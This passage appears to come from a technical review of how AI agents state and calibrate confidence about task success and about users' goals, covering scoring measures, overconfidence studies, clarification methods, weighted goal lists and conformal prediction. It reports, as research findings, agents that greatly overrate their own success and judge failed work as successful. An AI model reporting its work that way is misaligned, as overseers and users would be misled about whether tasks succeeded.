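Suppose an agent handles ten requests. For each one it names the user's most likely goal and states its confidence, and the user later reveals the real goal. These results are invented:

| Stated confidence | Requests | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one:

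Brier = (1/n) · Σ (p − y)²

At 90 per cent confidence, a right guess adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60 per cent, a right guess adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total for the ten guesses is 2.25, so the Brier score, which is the average and is better when lower, is 0.225.

If an agent states confidence p in a guess whose true chance of being right is q, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the penalty for misstating the chance, and it is zero only when p equals q. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, which, as *ConfidenceBench* (2026) explains, rewards honest reporting. The second term remains even if the agent is perfectly calibrated.

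Expected calibration error (ECE) groups guesses by stated confidence and finds the difference between average confidence and the share of right guesses in each group. It is the average of these differences, weighted by group size. Here the agent was right 80 per cent of the time when it stated 90 per cent confidence, and 40 per cent of the time when it stated 60. The ECE is therefore 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

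AUROC measures discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right guess has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The six right and four wrong guesses make 24 pairs. The right guess has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

The three measures can disagree, as two alternative ways of stating confidence in the same ten guesses show:

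| What the agent states | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60%, as above | 0.225 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 80% instead of 90%, 40% instead of 60% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 60% every time | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |

Correcting the figures to 80 and 40 per cent improves the Brier score and the ECE but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the order of the guesses is the same. An agent that always states 60 per cent, its overall success rate, has a perfect ECE even though its stated confidence does not distinguish right guesses from wrong ones. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns that ECE can reward this kind of forecast.

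The constant forecast is still a useful benchmark. If the overall success rate is r, always stating r gives a Brier score of r(1 − r). *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses a "Brier skill score" to measure improvement over this benchmark. An agent that scores worse than the benchmark would do better by ignoring the details of each case and always stating r.

### Answers, tasks and goals

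An agent that reports 90 per cent confidence could be estimating any of three probabilities. In the audit case, it might be estimating the probability that its list of reports over three years old is correct, that it will manage to delete them all, or that the user wants them deleted.

Most calibration studies measure the probability that an answer is correct or that a task will succeed. Very few measure the probability that the user has a particular goal.

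*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines confidence as the probability that the whole task will succeed, given what has happened so far. It uses this rather than the probability that the current step is correct, because several different steps may lead to a solution.

If acting on the wrong goal counts as failure, task success and the user's goal are connected:

P(success) = P(right goal) × P(success, given the right goal)

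An agent can be far too sure that it knows what the user wants and still estimate its overall chance of success correctly. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure of the goal and gives itself a 60 per cent chance of carrying it out, for an overall estimate of 54 per cent. If the true figures are 60 per cent for the goal and 90 per cent for carrying it out, the overall chance is still 54 per cent.

### Agents that expect to succeed

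Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 programming tasks to three of the leading models at the time. A second agent, running on the same model, estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. The researchers asked some of the agents that reviewed finished work simply to judge whether it was correct, and others to look for flaws first.

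| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | Predicted after looking for flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All three models greatly overestimated their success. In the ordinary reviews, their Brier scores were 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36. Stating each model's actual success rate every time would have given better scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. The models' predictions were also unreliable when they agreed. Before the work began, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87 per cent of tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right.

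Seeing the finished work did not help the agents tell good work from bad. For all three models, AUROC was slightly higher before the work than after it, though the differences could be due to chance. In one task, the agent estimated a 45 per cent chance of success beforehand because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing plausible code, it raised the estimate to 82 per cent, but the code failed.

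Confidence usually fell as the work went on. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 58 per cent a quarter of the way through, 37 per cent at the halfway point and 17 per cent at three quarters. Average confidence differed by no more than five points between successful and failed runs, and Claude's fell slightly more in the successful ones, so the decline does not suggest that the agent noticed it was in trouble. Claude's ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.19 by the halfway point, mainly because its falling average estimate was then close to its actual success rate. Gemini 3 Pro was a possible exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but that result rests on only 22 successes.

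Looking for flaws reduced overconfidence in all three models. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a failing one-line change an 85 per cent chance of being correct. The reviewer that looked for flaws gave the change 25 per cent after finding that another part of the program would still leave out the new information.

For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction only made the agent more pessimistic, lowering its confidence by 11 points on work that passed and 12 points on work that failed. Kaddour and colleagues got better calibration by applying Platt scaling to the ordinary reviews. This method uses known outcomes to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into a probability. The resulting ECE was 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the reviews that looked for flaws. The improvement is less impressive than it looks because the original scores had an AUROC of only 0.58, so the curve probably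 converted most of them to something close to 35 per cent.

Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more on failed work than on successful work, so looking for flaws may have given them information about whether the work had succeeded. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Later in 2026, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary's *Blind Spots* found the same overconfidence on tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer terminal. The models predicted their success from the task description alone. Each model then attempted every task 32 times, which gives a much better estimate of its real chance of success than a single attempt.

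| Model | Success, easier tasks | Overestimate | Success, harder tasks | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

GLM-5.2 is much larger than the other two. On one task, both GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88 per cent chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times out of 32, and Qwen3.5-9B never did.

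Qwen3.5-9B was more realistic on another task, where it predicted an 18 per cent success rate and succeeded in one of 32 attempts. But when it reviewed those attempts, it rated 31 of them as successes. As in the browser example, sensible doubt disappeared when there was finished work to review.

With enough labelled examples, a separate program can correct the average level of confidence. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained one on records of agents' work, using the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words at each step. On a set of very hard exam questions, the program reduced the ECE of the agents' stated confidence from 0.656 to 0.031. AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644, which means the program would still rank a failure above a success in about 36 per cent of comparisons between the two.

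### Answers in the model's own name

Language models can be fairly well calibrated before developers train them to be assistants. The finding that this training harms calibration dates back to work published in 2022, according to Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They compared six openly available models before and after the training, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Formatting the questions as a chat raised ECE by another 2.7 points.

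The damage varied a lot between models. With training and the chat format together, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the small Gemma 3 4B. One explanation is that some of the scoring systems used in training give higher scores to confident responses whether or not they are correct. *Position* (2026) also cites evidence that reinforcement learning can worsen calibration.

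Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depended on who had given it. They showed a model a question and one of its four possible answers, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. On average, the models were 16 to 27 points more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, depending on how they had to express their confidence. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, at 8 to 22 points.

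Instead of letting the model choose an answer, the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own, so a model could endorse several answers to one question. Its confidence in the four should add up to 100 per cent. The average total was between 198 and 315 per cent for answers presented as the model's own, and still between 135 and 243 per cent for answers presented as the user's.

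Kaddour and colleagues found no such consistent bias when models reviewed code. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own work 74 per cent on average and Gemini's 51 per cent, but Gemini also rated GPT's work higher, giving it 91 per cent and its own 72 per cent. The reviewers saw all the code as another agent's work. The bias may therefore depend less on a model recognising its own work than on where the answer appears in the conversation.

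### What carries over to a user's goal

The same measures apply to guesses about a user's goal, because a guess is right or wrong just as an answer is. Recalibration can work too, but only with examples of users whose real goals are known. A curve fitted to programming tasks might lower a stated confidence of 73 per cent to 35 per cent. Applying that curve to guesses about goals would make no sense, because it reflects how often the agents wrote working code on those tasks.

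Evidence that models are overconfident about tasks and answers doesn't establish the size, or even the direction, of their miscalibration about users' goals. A model may be overconfident about its code and too cautious about what users want. The existing evidence is a good reason to test an agent's confidence about goals separately.

The bias towards a model's own answers could plausibly affect an agent's guess about what the user wants, since that guess often appears in the agent's own earlier message. This would be particularly unhelpful because the agent's own words are not evidence of the user's goal.

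Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking how confident the model is, but this could backfire here. It works for a question about chemistry, where the user has no special authority. But if the agent's guess about intent is presented as a user message saying "I want the reports deleted", the agent should become nearly certain that the user wants deletion. Presenting the guess as a colleague's might avoid this, though the researchers did not test it.

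### Confidence about people

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested a different kind of inference about people, guessing an author's age. Three students had answered an exam question about happiness by hand. Six models had to match the answers to a male aged 17, a female aged 28 and a male aged 45. Random matching would get a third of the answers right. With no further information, the models did as follows:

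| Model | Correct | Average confidence | Gave the 17-year-old's answer to an adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 90% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, but its individual confidence figures didn't help predict whether it was right. Their correlation with correctness was −0.02 across four versions of the test. The correlation was clearly negative for Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o, which tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Only Claude Fable 5 had a clearly positive correlation, and it was weak, at 0.12.

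Lee chose the texts to be misleading, which is the main difficulty with these results. The 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously, while the 45-year-old wrote about hockey tickets. Suppose 80 per cent of formal, cautious answers come from adults. A model that assigns such an answer to an adult with 80 per cent confidence is well calibrated over many texts, but it will be wrong about the 17-year-old's every time. Three texts picked to defy expectations can show that models rely on a stereotype, but not how overconfident they are about writers in general.

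Lee also removed the list of ages and asked for an open estimate. Only 26 per cent of Claude Fable 5's estimates were within three years of 17, and three models never got that close. This suggests that a short list makes an inference look easier than it is, which also matters for goal recognition. But the open question was scored more strictly, since an estimate of 21 would count as wrong even though the nearest age on the list is 17.

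When Lee asked for a probability for each of the three people, some models became less certain. DeepSeek V4 had been 88 per cent confident when giving a single answer, but the spread of its probabilities implies that it gave its top choice no more than about 73 per cent on average. It was still far too confident, since it was right only 18 per cent of the time. Dividing 100 per cent between the three people may reduce overconfidence without improving the guesses.

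*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing stated confidence about a user's actual goals. Its system reads a person's emails or monitors their screen, then writes statements about them, each with a confidence from 1 to 10. For example, after seeing a wedding invitation, it might write that the user needs to buy or rent a suit. The users then judged whether the statements about them were true.

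| Evidence | People | Statements judged true | Brier score | Score for always stating the share that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 emails each | 18 | 76% | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Five days of screen activity | 5 | 79% | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Shaikh and colleagues call the system well calibrated in both tests. The email result is slightly better than a constant forecast, but the screen result is much worse. A forecast of 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25. In both tests the errors came mostly from too little confidence, the opposite of what Kaddour and colleagues found with code.

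Every email-based statement with the highest confidence was true, but the sample was small. People judged at most 180 statements from the full system, across all levels of confidence. Even if 60 of these had the highest score and all 60 were true, the underlying error rate could still be about 5 per cent, which is too high for the 98 per cent threshold for deleting files in the earlier example.

Many of the statements were also easier to get right than a guess about someone's goal. "Values their privacy" is true of almost everyone, and someone's employer is often clear from their emails. The system could choose what to make statements about, whereas an agent has to interpret whatever request it gets. The system could also be confidently wrong. One participant reported that it had treated a phishing email as evidence of their interests.

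The system's confidence scores rest on the assumption that a finding about answers also applies to inferences about users. Shaikh and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence instead of calculating it from word probabilities, because earlier research had found that stated confidence was better calibrated for answers. In a footnote, they acknowledge that confidence about a user is slightly different but say that the finding generalises.

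*Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026), a robotics paper, offers a rare example of recalibrating confidence about a person's intended task. Its model uses observations of someone operating a robot to score each instruction on a fixed list. The system adjusts these scores with temperature scaling, which is fitted on a separate set of examples and makes all the probabilities more or less extreme by the same rule. It then combines each new prediction with its previous estimate, which could count some observations twice, as with an agent that rereads the whole conversation at every turn.

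### What goal recognition benchmarks leave out

Goal recognition researchers know the actor's true goal, so they could test whether the stated probabilities are accurate. Most benchmarks still rely on the two measures that Ramírez and Geffner used, which do not test this. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) uses both measures and adds the time taken. *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping* (2026) adds precision and the number of planner calls, but does not measure calibration.

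Some researchers have made the rule stricter, but this problem remains. *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (2023) counts a goal as recognised only if it alone is ranked most likely, since a tie is less useful to an assistant. Gusmão and colleagues report precision, which penalises long lists of goals.

*Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition* (2021) is a partial exception. It checks the recogniser's estimated priors against the distribution that produced the test cases, but it does not check the posteriors in the same way, although an agent would act on those.

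*WoRD* (Anschel and Keren, November 2026) is a fuller exception. It predicts where robots, cars and pedestrians are heading by generating likely paths to each possible destination and checking how well they fit the movement so far. The paper scores the probabilities for all the destinations with a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2. On pedestrians at junctions, a standard classifier was right 57 per cent of the time and a simpler relative of the method 59 per cent, but their Brier scores were further apart, at 0.39 and 0.31. The full method was right 66 per cent of the time and scored 0.25.

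Anschel and Keren also report how often each method was confidently wrong, but those figures are hard to accept. In one simulation, the classifier was wrong about 12 per cent of the time, yet they list it as confidently wrong 25 per cent of the time.

Their most relevant test for an agent removed the true destination from the list. The recognisers then had to choose among three destinations, all of them wrong:

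| Method | Average confidence in its favourite | Cases with at least 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80% | 3% |
| Particle filter | 82% | 38% |
| Distance and heading only | 98% | 95% |
| Earlier method with one filter per destination | 100% | 100% |

Anschel and Keren present this as evidence that their method becomes uncertain when nothing fits. Its confidence almost always stayed below 90 per cent, so an agent that acted only above that level would seldom have acted on a wrong goal. But 80 per cent is still high confidence in a destination the actor was not heading for. With the invented payoffs for the audit request, an agent 80 per cent sure that the user wanted deletion would ask first. If its question offered only deletion or archiving, though, a user who wanted some automatic emails switched off could not choose a correct answer.

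## Ways for an agent to hold several readings of a request (2023–2026)

An agent can ask a useful question about a request only if it has kept more than one reading of it. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a study of systems in which people and AI create things together, reports that existing systems tend to settle on one interpretation and act on it. It also warns that keeping many interpretations without tracking how plausible each one is could overwhelm users.

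Researchers have tried several ways of recording the doubt. For the request to "clear out the old reports before the audit", an agent might store one of these records (the figures are invented):

| Design | Record for the audit request | How it updates | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 55% confident | The model writes a new score at each step | A few words |
| Two scores | Request 0.8 unclear, 90% confident in the next action | The model writes new scores at each step | A short explanation at each step |
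| Sampled answers | Six of ten simulated users want deletion, four want an archive | The agent samples again | About ten more answers from the model |
| Weighted list | Delete 51%, archive 40%, hide evidence 4%, none of these 5% | The agent reweighs, adds and removes goals | Several model calls per turn |
| Goals inside a planner | A probability and a plan for each goal | Bayes' rule, after each action or remark | A formal model of the task and planning for every goal |
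| Set with a coverage guarantee | Delete or archive | The agent recalculates the set from new probabilities | Past requests whose real goals are known |

### One score or two

A confidence score of 55 per cent could mean that the task is hard. The folder might hold five versions of every report, so the agent isn't sure it can pick out the final ones. It could also mean that the agent doesn't know whether the user wants files deleted. The agent should look more closely at the files in the first case and ask the user in the second, but it can't tell from the score alone which case applies.

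Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, separated the two kinds of doubt by changing the prompt. At each step, the agent does the following in a single model call:

1. It reasons about the task.
2. It rates how unclear the request is and explains why. A rating of 0 means there is only one correct interpretation, 0.5 means the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 means critical details are missing.
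3. It chooses an action and rates its confidence that the action will help to complete the task.
4. If the request's rating is 0.5 or higher, it asks for clarification instead of taking the action.

The ratings and explanations stay in the agent's history, so it can use them at later steps.

Matsnev tested this with five models on 100 shopping tasks and 100 simulated household tasks, half of them deliberately underspecified. A shopping request might omit the product's colour, and a household request might become "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an underspecified task, it received the full instruction.

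The main measure was F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were needed with the share of unclear tasks it asked about. On the household tasks, agents with two confidence scores averaged an F1 of 0.68 across the models. Agents with a single score averaged 0.39 if they discarded it after each step and 0.50 if they kept it. Using two scores improved F1 by 73 and 36 per cent, respectively.

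These gains are less impressive next to an agent that always asks, which would have an F1 of about 0.67 because half the tasks were unclear. The two-score agents barely beat that on household tasks and averaged only 0.46 on shopping. Accuracy, the share of tasks on which the agent correctly chose whether to ask, is more informative here. It averaged 68 per cent on household tasks but 49 per cent on shopping, no better than chance.

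The second score may not explain the whole improvement, because the two-score prompt also instructed the model to be meticulous about any detail left open, while the other prompts only instructed it to ask if the goal was ambiguous. A fairer comparison would give the single-score agents the same instruction.

The request ratings also meant different things in different models. When Matsnev raised the threshold for asking from 0.5 to 0.75, GPT-5.1's F1 on the household tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.07, while DeepSeek's rose from 0.72 to 0.88. A designer would have to set the threshold separately for each model.

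Separating the scores did not eliminate overconfidence. GPT-5.1's confidence in its actions exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks, with an expected calibration error between 0.24 and 0.66 across the three prompts. Average task success was slightly lower with two scores (27.0 per cent) than with the simplest prompt (28.6 per cent). Matsnev attributes the drop to the model having to split its reasoning between more jobs, although a difference that small could be chance.

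In the audit case, a rating of 0.8 would lead the agent to ask, but the possible readings would appear only in the written explanation, if at all.

### Sampling what the user might mean

Sampling makes the readings themselves part of the record. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, proposed a method called Intent-Sim, which simulates the user's answers to a question before deciding whether to ask it:

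1. The language model writes one clarifying question about the request.
2. The model plays the user and answers the question ten times, with some randomness.
3. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing.
4. The share of answers in each group serves as the probability of that reading, and the program calculates the entropy of these probabilities.

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread:

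H = −Σ p · log₂ p

The entropy of the simulated answers is zero if they all agree. In one of Zhang and Choi's examples, a system must translate "There, on the trunk" into French. Sixty per cent of the simulated answers were about the back of a car and 40 per cent about a storage chest, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. The simulated answers to another question split 80 to 20, which gives 0.72 bits, so a system that can ask only a few questions should ask about the trunk first.

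Zhang and Choi tested this by letting the system ask about only 10 per cent of cases, those with the highest entropy. They measured the resulting improvement as a share of the improvement from clarifying every case. Choosing cases at random would give a share of 10 per cent. Intent-Sim's share ranged from 6 to 24 per cent, depending on the task and model, and averaged about 14. The 2023 abstract describes the gain as double that of random choice, but this was true for only one of the six combinations of task and model. The abstract of the published version, Zhang and Choi (2025), omits the claim.

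The models were GPT-3 and small versions of Llama 2, so current models may do better. The test also supplied clarifying questions and answers that were written with access to the possible interpretations. It therefore measured how well the method chose when to ask.

Intent-Sim can miss a reading that its question doesn't cover. If the question is "Should I delete the reports or archive them?", the simulated users are unlikely to reply that they meant the automatic emails. Ten samples are also too few to capture rare readings reliably. A reading with a probability of 4 per cent will be absent from all ten about two-thirds of the time.

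The grouping step could also hide uncertainty. The method treats two answers as equivalent if either implies the other, then joins any chain of equivalent answers into one group. "Delete them" and "move them to the archive" both imply "get them out of the folder", so that one vague answer could merge the two groups and reduce the entropy to zero. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) makes the more general point that loosely defined clarifications can distort estimates of ambiguity.

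Sampling can also separate a hard task from an unclear one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, have a model propose several readings of the user's goal and estimate the probability of each possible next action under each reading. Write pₖ for these probabilities under reading k, and p̄ for their average over all K readings. The total doubt about the next action then has two parts:

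H(p̄) = [H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(pₖ)] + (1/K) Σ H(pₖ)

The part in square brackets is the disagreement between readings. The other part is the average doubt that remains within a reading.

Suppose the agent samples five readings of the audit request, three for archiving and two for deletion, and each reading leaves no doubt about what to do next. The disagreement between readings is 0.97 bits, so the agent should ask the user. Now suppose all five readings are for archiving, but there are two archive folders and the agent can't tell which is current. The disagreement is zero and the doubt within each reading is 1 bit, so the agent should look inside the folders.

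Li and colleagues' system asks the user when disagreement is above a threshold, checks the facts when only the remaining doubt is above a threshold, and otherwise acts. It succeeded in 28 per cent of simulated customer service tasks, more than the strongest earlier method, and took about two fewer steps. Li and colleagues also classified 19,022 events from these tasks by where the missing information was. The agent needed a fact about the world in 89 per cent of them and information about the user's wishes in 11 per cent, so an agent that asked the user about every doubt would ask many questions it could answer itself.

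### A written list of weighted goals

An agent that samples new readings at every turn can lose one it had before, which a written list would keep. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called GOOD that maintains such a list during a conversation. After each exchange, a language model proposes new or revised sets of goals, removes those that no longer seem likely, and ranks the rest. Another part of the system then chooses an action or a topic to ask about.

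In one version, the model ranks the goals by comparing them in pairs. The more likely goal in each pair gets two points for a win, and the other gets two for a loss. The score is the share of points that are wins:

score = wins / (wins + losses)

This ranks the goals but doesn't give the probability of each. Suppose the model compares deletion, archiving and concealment in pairs, and always picks the more likely goal. Deletion wins twice, archiving once and concealment never, so their scores are 100, 50 and 0 per cent, whereas their probabilities in the earlier example were 54, 42 and 4 per cent. An agent that read the score as a probability would be certain of deletion when the choice between deletion and archiving was nearly even.

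*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes GOOD as updating differently, by having the model simulate a user with each goal and applying Bayes' rule to the likelihood of the user's words. That would suit an agent better, because an agent needs to know how much more likely one goal is than the others.

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking on 30 multiple-choice questions that had known answers but were not about users' goals. When the right answer was among 20 candidates, comparing pairs found it every time. Asking a model to pick the most likely candidate, or to give each one a probability, worked 56 to 63 per cent of the time. When the system had to generate the candidates itself, comparing pairs found the right answer 33 per cent of the time. A model that answered the question directly, without a list, was right 37 per cent of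 the time.

Better ranking therefore did nothing to make up for poor candidates. In fuller tests on shopping, household robots and coding, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat the systems without lists in each domain, at a somewhat higher cost per turn. This comparison favours GOOD because it counts only the best-scoring version in each domain. Language models also did most of the scoring.

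A more informative list would also record the reasons for each weight. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) does this for predictions about world events, storing a probability, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. For the audit request, the same format might look like this:

| Reading | Probability | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
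| Delete old files | 51% | "Clear out" often means getting rid of things | Some of the reports are recent |
| Archive drafts | 40% | Most reports have superseded drafts | No archive folder on this drive |
| Hide evidence | 4% | An old email about a dispute with the auditors | Company policy requires deletion after three years |
| None of these | 5% | Nothing yet | The folder does contain old reports |

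*Track, Rank, Crack* (2026), a paper on answering questions that take several searches, describes a way to update such a list. After every tool call, the agent adds any new facts, decides whether each fact supports or contradicts each hypothesis, and adds hypotheses it had not considered. Confirmed facts stay on the list, so the agent can still use a fact that seemed irrelevant at first if a new reading makes it important.

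The last row keeps the agent from dividing all its belief among wrong goals, but it needs its own likelihood. One rough estimate is how often users make such remarks across all kinds of requests.

Take the earlier example, in which the user makes three remarks that fit the email reading. Each had a likelihood of 4 in 10,000 under deletion and 1 in 10,000 under archiving or concealment. If the agent uses 1 in 1,000 for "none of these", the probabilities change as follows:

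| Evidence so far | Deletion | None of these |
|---|---|---|
| The request | 51% | 5% |
| One remark | 68% | 17% |
| Two remarks | 60% | 37% |
| Three remarks | 39% | 60% |

Adding this row keeps the agent from ever becoming confident enough to delete, whereas the probability of deletion previously rose to 98.7 per cent. By the third remark, the agent also has good reason to look for a new reading. This result depends on the guess of 1 in 1,000. At 4 in 10,000 or less, the probability of the last row would never rise relative to that of deletion.

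An agent can also consider the stakes of each reading. *GIST-CMTF* (2026) gives the example of "take care of this email", which could mean summarising it, drafting a reply, sending one or archiving the message. Its system ranks these goals by confidence. It may treat the request as ambiguous if two scores are close, if details are missing, or if the leading goal would commit the agent to an action such as sending or deleting. Under the last rule, an agent could check before deleting the reports even if deletion scored far higher than the other goals.

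A system can also show the user its list of readings. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to respond to an ambiguous request with several interpretations and an answer for each. The training rewarded covering the valid answers when a request was ambiguous and penalised extra answers when the request was clear. This avoids a round of questions when the user wants information. An agent can't both keep and delete the same file, but it could show what it would do under each reading and let the user choose.

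### Language models inside a Bayesian planner

In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) used the language model for a much narrower task. Their inverse-planning system, CLIPS, uses a planner to work out what someone with each goal would do, and uses the language model only to estimate how likely that person would be to use particular words.

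In the main test, a person and a robot assistant move around a grid with coloured keys, locked doors and four gems. The person wants one of the gems, walks part of the way and then gives an instruction such as "Can you pass me the red key?", although there are three red keys. CLIPS interprets it in five steps:

1. It lists every possible goal and gives each the same probability.
2. For each goal, it plans what the person and the assistant should do together, allowing for some mistakes.
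3. It multiplies each goal's weight by the probability of the person's latest action under that plan.
4. When the person speaks, it considers short commands that would summarise part of the plan, such as "hand over key 2". The language model estimates how likely a person is to express each command in the words they used, and CLIPS multiplies the goal's weight by the combined likelihood.
5. It rescales the weights to add up to one and picks the assistant's action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals.

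The likelihood in step 4 adds up every command c that could lie behind the words u, given the plan π:

P(u | π) = Σ P(u | c) · P(c | π)

In the red key example, the person's movements and words together suggest that they want the yellow gem, so CLIPS fetches the red key that helps them reach it. In another example, the person asks CLIPS to open a red door, but there are two. CLIPS can't infer whether they want the blue gem or the green one, so it opens the door that leads to both.

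Like Goldman and colleagues' recogniser, CLIPS does not treat its own actions as evidence of what the person wants. If it did, it might infer from its own inaction that the person wanted a gem they could reach without help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with 100 people and with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, on 30 of these problems:

| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Precision in choosing how to help | Correlation with people's judgments of the goal |
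|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 74% | 97% | 0.93 |
| People | 67% | 83% | – |
| CLIPS with words only | 55% | 90% | 0.74 |
| CLIPS with actions only | 31% | 43% | 0.15 |
| GPT-4V | 29% | 39% | 0.10 |

Giving each of the four gems an equal chance would score 25 per cent, and GPT-4V was barely better. But it is now an old model, had one attempt at each problem, and saw only the last frame of an animation that people watched in full. The comparison between versions of CLIPS is more useful. Combining words with actions raised the probability of the true goal by 19 points over words alone.

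To use CLIPS, somebody has to write a formal description of every possible action. CLIPS also has to consider every goal, and it cannot ask questions. For future work, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest proposing goals more selectively and planning that accounts for what the assistant could learn.

Equal priors are also a problem for the audit request because they would again make concealment the most likely reading. The method would work just as well with realistic priors, but a designer would have to supply them.

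### Sets that usually contain the right reading

Conformal prediction replaces a single guess with a set of candidates that includes the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent. It needs a collection of past requests for which the agent recorded its probabilities and the users' real goals are known. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) describes the standard version, split conformal prediction, which works for any way of scoring the candidates. With the agent's probabilities as the basis for the scores, it goes like this:

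1. For each of the n past requests, calculate 1 minus the probability that the agent gave to the real goal.
2. Sort these scores from smallest to largest. For an error rate of α, take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and call it q.
3. For a new request, include every goal whose probability is at least 1 − q.

The guarantee is then

P(the real goal is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 past requests and an error rate of 10 per cent, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.85, the set for a new request includes every goal with a probability of at least 15 per cent. In the audit case, these goals are deletion (54 per cent) and archiving (42 per cent). Because the set contains two goals, the agent should ask.

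This works even if the agent's probabilities are badly calibrated. An agent that is often confidently wrong will have some very high scores among its past requests, so q will be high and its sets will be large. But the guarantee has conditions that matter a lot for requests.

New requests have to come from the same distribution as the past ones. A threshold set using one company's requests may fail at another company, or after an update changes what users ask the agent to do.

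The guarantee also holds only on average over all requests. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026), on image search, notes that a single threshold gives uneven coverage across query types, so it calculates one for each type. In the audit case, the 90 per cent guarantee could hold even if the set left out concealment every time it was the real goal, because users with that goal are so rare. Separate thresholds for each type of request would not fix this, since honest and dishonest users may send the same request.

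The right reading must also be among the candidates. If the agent samples its readings and the right one appears among them for only 80 per cent of requests, no threshold can raise coverage above 80 per cent. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) calls this limit the matchability ceiling.

The agent could treat an empty set as a warning that this has happened. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets an empty set as a sign that a case is too unusual for any of the known categories. But in the audit example the set can never be empty, because the probabilities of the three readings have to add up to 100 per cent. At least one reading will always have 33 per cent or more, well above the cut-off of 15. For an empty set to be possible, the agent would have to score each reading by its likelihood before rescaling.

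*Show, Don't Ask* (2026), also about image search, recalculates the set after each answer from the user and commits to a result when the set is small enough or no turns remain. Committing because turns have run out does little harm when a mistake means showing the wrong image, but an agent with two readings left should not delete files for that reason.

### Whether agents act on what they write

A written list of possible readings helps control an agent only if the list is connected to what the agent does. A model could write that there is a 51 per cent chance the user wants a deletion, then act as if that reading were certain. It might also keep track of several readings without writing them down, in which case the list would be extra work with little benefit.

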